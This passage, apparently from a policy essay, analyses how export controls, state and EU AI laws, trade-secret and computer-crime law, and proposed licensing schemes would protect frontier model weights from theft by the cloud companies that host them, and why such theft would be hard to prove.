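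The 2025 rule would not have covered most such engineers, because it exempts permanent employees of companies based in the United States or another listed place. The June letter at first exempted nobody. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading, it could have required licences for foreign employees who only maintain AI infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ many such people. Although the letter was addressed to Anthropic, export law forbids anyone to store or transfer an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A host that knew about the letter therefore could not safely ignore it.

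Merely holding a developer's weights probably does not count as a release under export controls. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that, according to BIS, "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as one. A technician who could read the weights from a server's memory but never does has not legally received them. Export controls therefore give a host a reason to keep foreign staff from opening the weights, but not to stop an American executive from copying them for the company's own use.

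### Security duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI directly address the security of weights. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code |
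|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the duty** | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same developers | Developers that sign it and have models with systemic risk |
| **Weights** | Publish and follow practices to secure "unreleased model weights" | Closely follows SB 53 | Encrypt stored weights, control access and list every place that holds them |
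| **Insiders** | "internal or external parties" | Closely follows SB 53 | Set a security goal that covers "insider threats" |
| **Other companies' servers** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included in the list of places |
| **Reporting a theft** | Only if it leads to death or injury | Closely follows SB 53, within 72 hours | Serious breaches, normally within five days |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects weights from "internal or external parties." That covers a Google technician either way, so the law avoids the argument that Habryka and Karnofsky had about Anthropic's policy. But it leaves the level of protection to the developer. Anthropic could comply by writing that it relies on its hosts' security and contracts, and then doing so. A specific promise has more force than before, because California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of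 a developer's published framework, though that is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

"Unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could mean weights the developer has not published, which would include Claude's, or weights of models not yet on sale, which would exclude every model on Bedrock. The first reading makes more sense because weights can still be stolen after the model goes on sale.

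SB 53 also applies to Google, which develops leading models itself, but Google's framework has to cover only its own models. Google must explain how it protects Gemini's weights but not how it protects Claude's, which it hosts for Anthropic. The law's reporting rule also does little to protect a developer from its host. If Google secretly copied Claude to improve Gemini, probably nobody would die or get hurt as a direct result, and a fall in Anthropic's share price does not count as property damage under the law. Anthropic would therefore have nothing to report under SB 53 even if it found out.

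The EU code is the most detailed of the three. It calls for confidential computing where feasible, limits on who can enter data centres, and background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its "physical infrastructure". Even when Amazon owns that infrastructure, the duty falls on Anthropic, which has to obtain the necessary access and promises from Amazon. Anthropic could at least tell Amazon that European law requires those terms.

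NIS2, the EU's general cyber-security directive, requires cloud companies to manage risks to their own systems and report significant incidents. The most important companies face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties protect weights from hackers and careless employees, as they do a bank's records, but they are not designed for a host whose own management wants the data.

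#### The unpublished federal framework

A separate federal arrangement covers new models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a framework through which developers can voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

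The public accounts of the framework cover which models qualify, who may use them early and when developers may release them. None describes a security requirement for the companies that host the weights. The unpublished text could contain one, and the government would have good reason to want it, because restricting early access to a dangerous model achieves little if a less secure host already has a copy. Even if it does, a host that is not a party to the framework would be bound only by its contract with the developer.

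### What a developer could claim after a theft

Trade-secret law binds the host directly. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a developer can sue anyone who takes or uses its secret information without permission, if it took reasonable steps to protect the information and the information has economic value because it is secret. Closed weights almost certainly qualify. A host might argue that a developer failed to take reasonable steps if it left readable weights on a competitor's machines, but courts commonly accept that a company can disclose a secret under a confidentiality agreement and still meet this requirement.

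A court could order the host to stop using the weights and to pay for the developer's losses and any further profit the host made from them. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court could award up to twice that amount in additional damages. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime. An individual can get up to ten years in prison, and a company can be fined up to the greater of $5 million or three times the value of the secret. If the weights were worth $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $30 billion, which would add a lot to the expected penalty for theft if prosecutors could prove the case.

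The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives weaker protection. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go into parts of it that are off limits to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to see information does not break this law by using it for a bad purpose. The host owns the server and its engineer may be allowed into it for maintenance, so the developer would have to show that its part of the server was off limits to the engineer. That seems plausible for rented capacity, where the developer decides who can log in, but much harder on Bedrock, where Amazon operates the model.

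A contract claim could be simpler, because the developer would only have to show that the host broke its promise. But cloud contracts often cap damages, and a large developer would need to negotiate an exception for stolen weights. Some technology contracts also let visiting engineers later use whatever they remember, which could give the host a defence if it learned the developer's methods without copying any files.

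#### Why proof would be hard

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets for the benefit of China. Google, the victim, had the records of what Ding had uploaded. But if a developer suspected its cloud host of stealing its weights, the host would have the access logs and the machines, and most of the witnesses would be its employees.

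A developer can demand those records once a lawsuit is under way, but a judge may dismiss a suit based only on suspicion before it gets that far. A competing model that made the same unusual mistakes would be helpful evidence. If the host had retrained the stolen weights, an expert with access to both sets of weights could probably show that one came from the other. If the host had used Claude's answers to train a new model, the weights would not match, and the host could say that it had collected the answers as an ordinary customer or found them online. Getting the answers in either way might break Anthropic's terms of use, but it would not prove that anyone had stolen the weights.

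The best evidence that a cloud host stole a developer's weights would probably come from one of the host's employees. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, so an engineer at the host could give them internal documents without breaking trade-secret law. This makes theft riskier for everyone who takes part in it.

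### Proposals to bind hosts directly

Most published proposals would have the host monitor the developer. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could secure AI systems, keep records of large training runs, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce the law by cutting them off. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and be able to shut down their models. The Remote Access Security Act would similarly help the government stop foreign customers from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy.

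Critics object that such schemes cost money, expose customers' confidential work and may drive customers to clouds in other countries. The schemes also create a problem for a developer whose host is a competitor, because a host that has to verify a training run learns more about it, and a legal duty to be able to shut a model down strengthens the host's existing power to do so. Only the first of the four roles, securing AI systems, would directly protect the developer's weights, and someone other than the host would still need to check the work.

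The unenforced 2025 rule contains a better model for such checks. It lets data centres apply for approved status to import large numbers of chips. If one company owns the chips and another operates them, both need approval, and the applicant must identify the other companies involved in running the site. BIS can then examine the site's landlord and security guards as well as the company on the contract. The scheme was meant to keep chips and models from hostile countries, but a regulator could ask the same companies to say who can read a tenant's weights.

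The Trump administration objected that the 2025 rule as a whole "stifled American innovation". A security licence for hosts would also take time to get during a shortage of computing capacity, and smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda might find it harder to afford than Amazon would. That could leave developers with fewer hosts and make them more dependent on their largest investors. Congress would probably also have to pass a new law, because export powers do not normally cover an American company's servers in the United States. A narrower law could apply only to the most capable models and require anyone who hosts them to keep access logs that go straight to the developer and to accept inspections by an independent company.
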